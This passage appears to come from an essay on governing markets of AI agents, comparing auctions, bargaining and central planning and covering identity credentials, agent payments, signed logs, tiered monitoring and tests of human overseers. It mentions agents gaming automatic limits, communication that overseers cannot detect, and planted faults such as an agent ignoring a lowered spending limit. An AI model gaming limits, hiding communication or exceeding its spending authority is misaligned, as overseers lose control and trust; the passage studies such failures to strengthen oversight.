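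These tools are most useful for bargaining, because each agent has to judge a stranger before making a deal. An auctioneer mainly needs to know who is bidding and whether they can pay. A planner needs identities to stop one principal from claiming several shares.

According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards are mature, but no widely trusted body issues identities to agents on the open internet. They compare the gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult when nobody tracks who might rely on it.

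#### Payments

Payment companies already identify some purchases as made by agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026, lets some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar systems around the same time.

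Payment records suit auctions and bargaining, since both usually end in a payment. The record can help establish who authorised the agent, but not whether the agent chose well. A planner that gives hours away leaves no payment to check, so it needs a signed record of each assignment.

To catch misunderstandings, Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents send a structured statement of the terms before they commit. A clearance period would then give their principals time to object. This would have helped the company buying servers, but an agent buying computing time for tonight can't wait a day.

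#### Shared logs

If A and C negotiate, each company's records hold half of the evidence. Reid and colleagues propose that each organisation sign a log of its own agents' actions and that a shared identity system connect the logs. A signature shows that the organisation vouches for its account, but not that the account is true. Tomašev and colleagues would also store records in a ledger that nobody can secretly alter.

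Combining separate logs matters most for bargaining, because an auctioneer or a planner already has most of the important messages in one place. A permanent record would still stop the auctioneer or planner from rewriting those messages after a complaint.

Auditors may be unable to identify a culprit even with a complete log, because harm can result from many decisions that were each reasonable. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose treating a coordinated group of agents as a single legal entity, much like a company. Victims could then sue the group, but they might not be compensated unless the law also required it to hold money or insurance.

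#### Monitoring and trading halts

Agents act too fast for people to approve every step, so Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight. AI monitors would watch the whole market and flag suspicious activity. Automated adjudicators could then freeze an account or a transaction while they gathered evidence. Human experts would decide the most serious, novel or complex cases.

Such monitors work best on price records because the records are uniform. In a planned system, one monitor could watch every assignment, but it should not belong to the planner's operator, because the operator's conduct also needs checking.

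Halts work much better within one market than across several. If a fault spreads between marketplaces, no operator can stop all of them, and Reid and colleagues say it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that ordered a wider halt. They recommend keeping the exact trigger for automatic limits on shared resources secret so that agents can't game it. But secrecy also makes it harder for users to tell whether the operator applied the limits fairly. An independent auditor could see the trigger without publishing it.

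#### Contracts without a middleman

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a programme with nearly £50 million to fund research on tools for direct bargaining. *Scaling Trust* (2026), the programme's thesis, proposes that agents make secure contracts with one another without intermediaries. An agent would work out what its user wants, negotiate, choose a secure way to carry out the deal, and report back in a form the user can verify. ARIA plans to test the tools in an Arena, a physical space in the UK where agents will run organisations that trade with one another and sell real products.

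A deal that its parties can verify may still be invisible to everyone else. One of the thesis's examples is proof that an agent has erased confidential data. Erasing the data protects its owner but may also destroy evidence an investigator needs. The thesis also lists communication that overseers can't detect as one of AI agents' new abilities. A regulator would need its own right to inspect deals, because tools designed to protect the parties won't necessarily give it access.

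### Concentrated power and scattered responsibility

The best political argument for a central planner is that the public can hold one party responsible. A court can demand to see the planner's objective, a newspaper can compare promised results with actual ones, and a legislature can order a change that takes effect everywhere. When thousands of agents trade separately, each agent's principal can blame the other principals or the market.

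Inspecting a central planner does little good if nobody can make it obey. An operator that controls everyone's access to computing time can punish its critics by giving them less. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation can reduce people's incentives to develop skills. That would weaken public oversight, because people who no longer know how to run a business will find bad plans harder to recognise. ARIA objects even to shared trading platforms, because a company that sets everyone's rules and fees can also see everything they do.

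Defenders of planning can reply that no single body needs to hold all this power. Elected officials could set the objective, a separate operator could run the program, and independent auditors could check its results. PJM works somewhat like this, with a federal regulator that approves its rules and an outside monitor that reports on its market. The reply is strongest when users can also leave. If a coordinator treats C badly, C's principal can buy computing time from another provider. Under a planner for a whole economy, the principal would have no other provider, and the planner's operator might also control the auditors' budgets.

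Defenders of trade can argue that people can still be held accountable when decisions are scattered. If every agent has a known principal who must pay for the harm it causes, that principal has a reason to supervise it. A bad decision by one principal also usually affects fewer people than a bad central plan. Holding principals liable works well when investigators can trace the harm to particular agents, and group liability could cover some of the other cases.

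The identity credentials and payment networks that make trade accountable also create new centres of power. A company that issues most agents' identities could shut an agent out of every market by withdrawing its credential, and a dominant payment network could do much the same. Dispersed trade will therefore limit power only if agents can choose among identity issuers and payment networks, and can appeal when one excludes them. Trade can also concentrate power without these tools, if richer people have better agents that keep making them richer.

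A planner with a published objective seems easier to hold to account than many agents making private deals when the group is small and its members can leave. But in a whole economy, the danger of giving one operator so much power seems to outweigh that advantage.

### Testing the overseers

Reid and colleagues suggest testing human reviewers by giving them records of finished work and asking what happened, why, and where someone could have stepped in. They also recommend planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Researchers could use both tests together to compare oversight under prices, bargaining and central planning.

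The same agents would divide the same computing budget under four arrangements: an auction, direct bargaining, a coordinator with an explicit objective, and a language model with only general instructions. In some runs, the researchers would plant a fault, such as an agent that ignores a lowered spending limit, a false record that other agents believe, or an operator that secretly favours C. An operator can favour C under any arrangement with a centre, for instance by ignoring some of B's bids in the auction. Runs without faults would show how often reviewers raise false alarms.

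For live oversight, researchers would count the faults reviewers noticed before the work ended. For reconstruction, they would give reviewers a fixed time to name the responsible agent and its principal and explain the cause of a fault. For intervention, they would measure the value lost between the alarm and the stop, and the amount of honest work the stop interrupted.

They could then increase the number of agents tenfold while keeping the same reviewers. If reviewers did much worse with bargaining but recovered given unlimited time, the main problem would be the volume of messages, and better search tools might solve it. If extra time didn't help, the problem would be missing evidence or misleading accounts in the records. And if reviewers could explain the explicit planner's decisions but not the language model's, planning would be easier to audit because its objective is written down,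 not because there is a single decision-maker.
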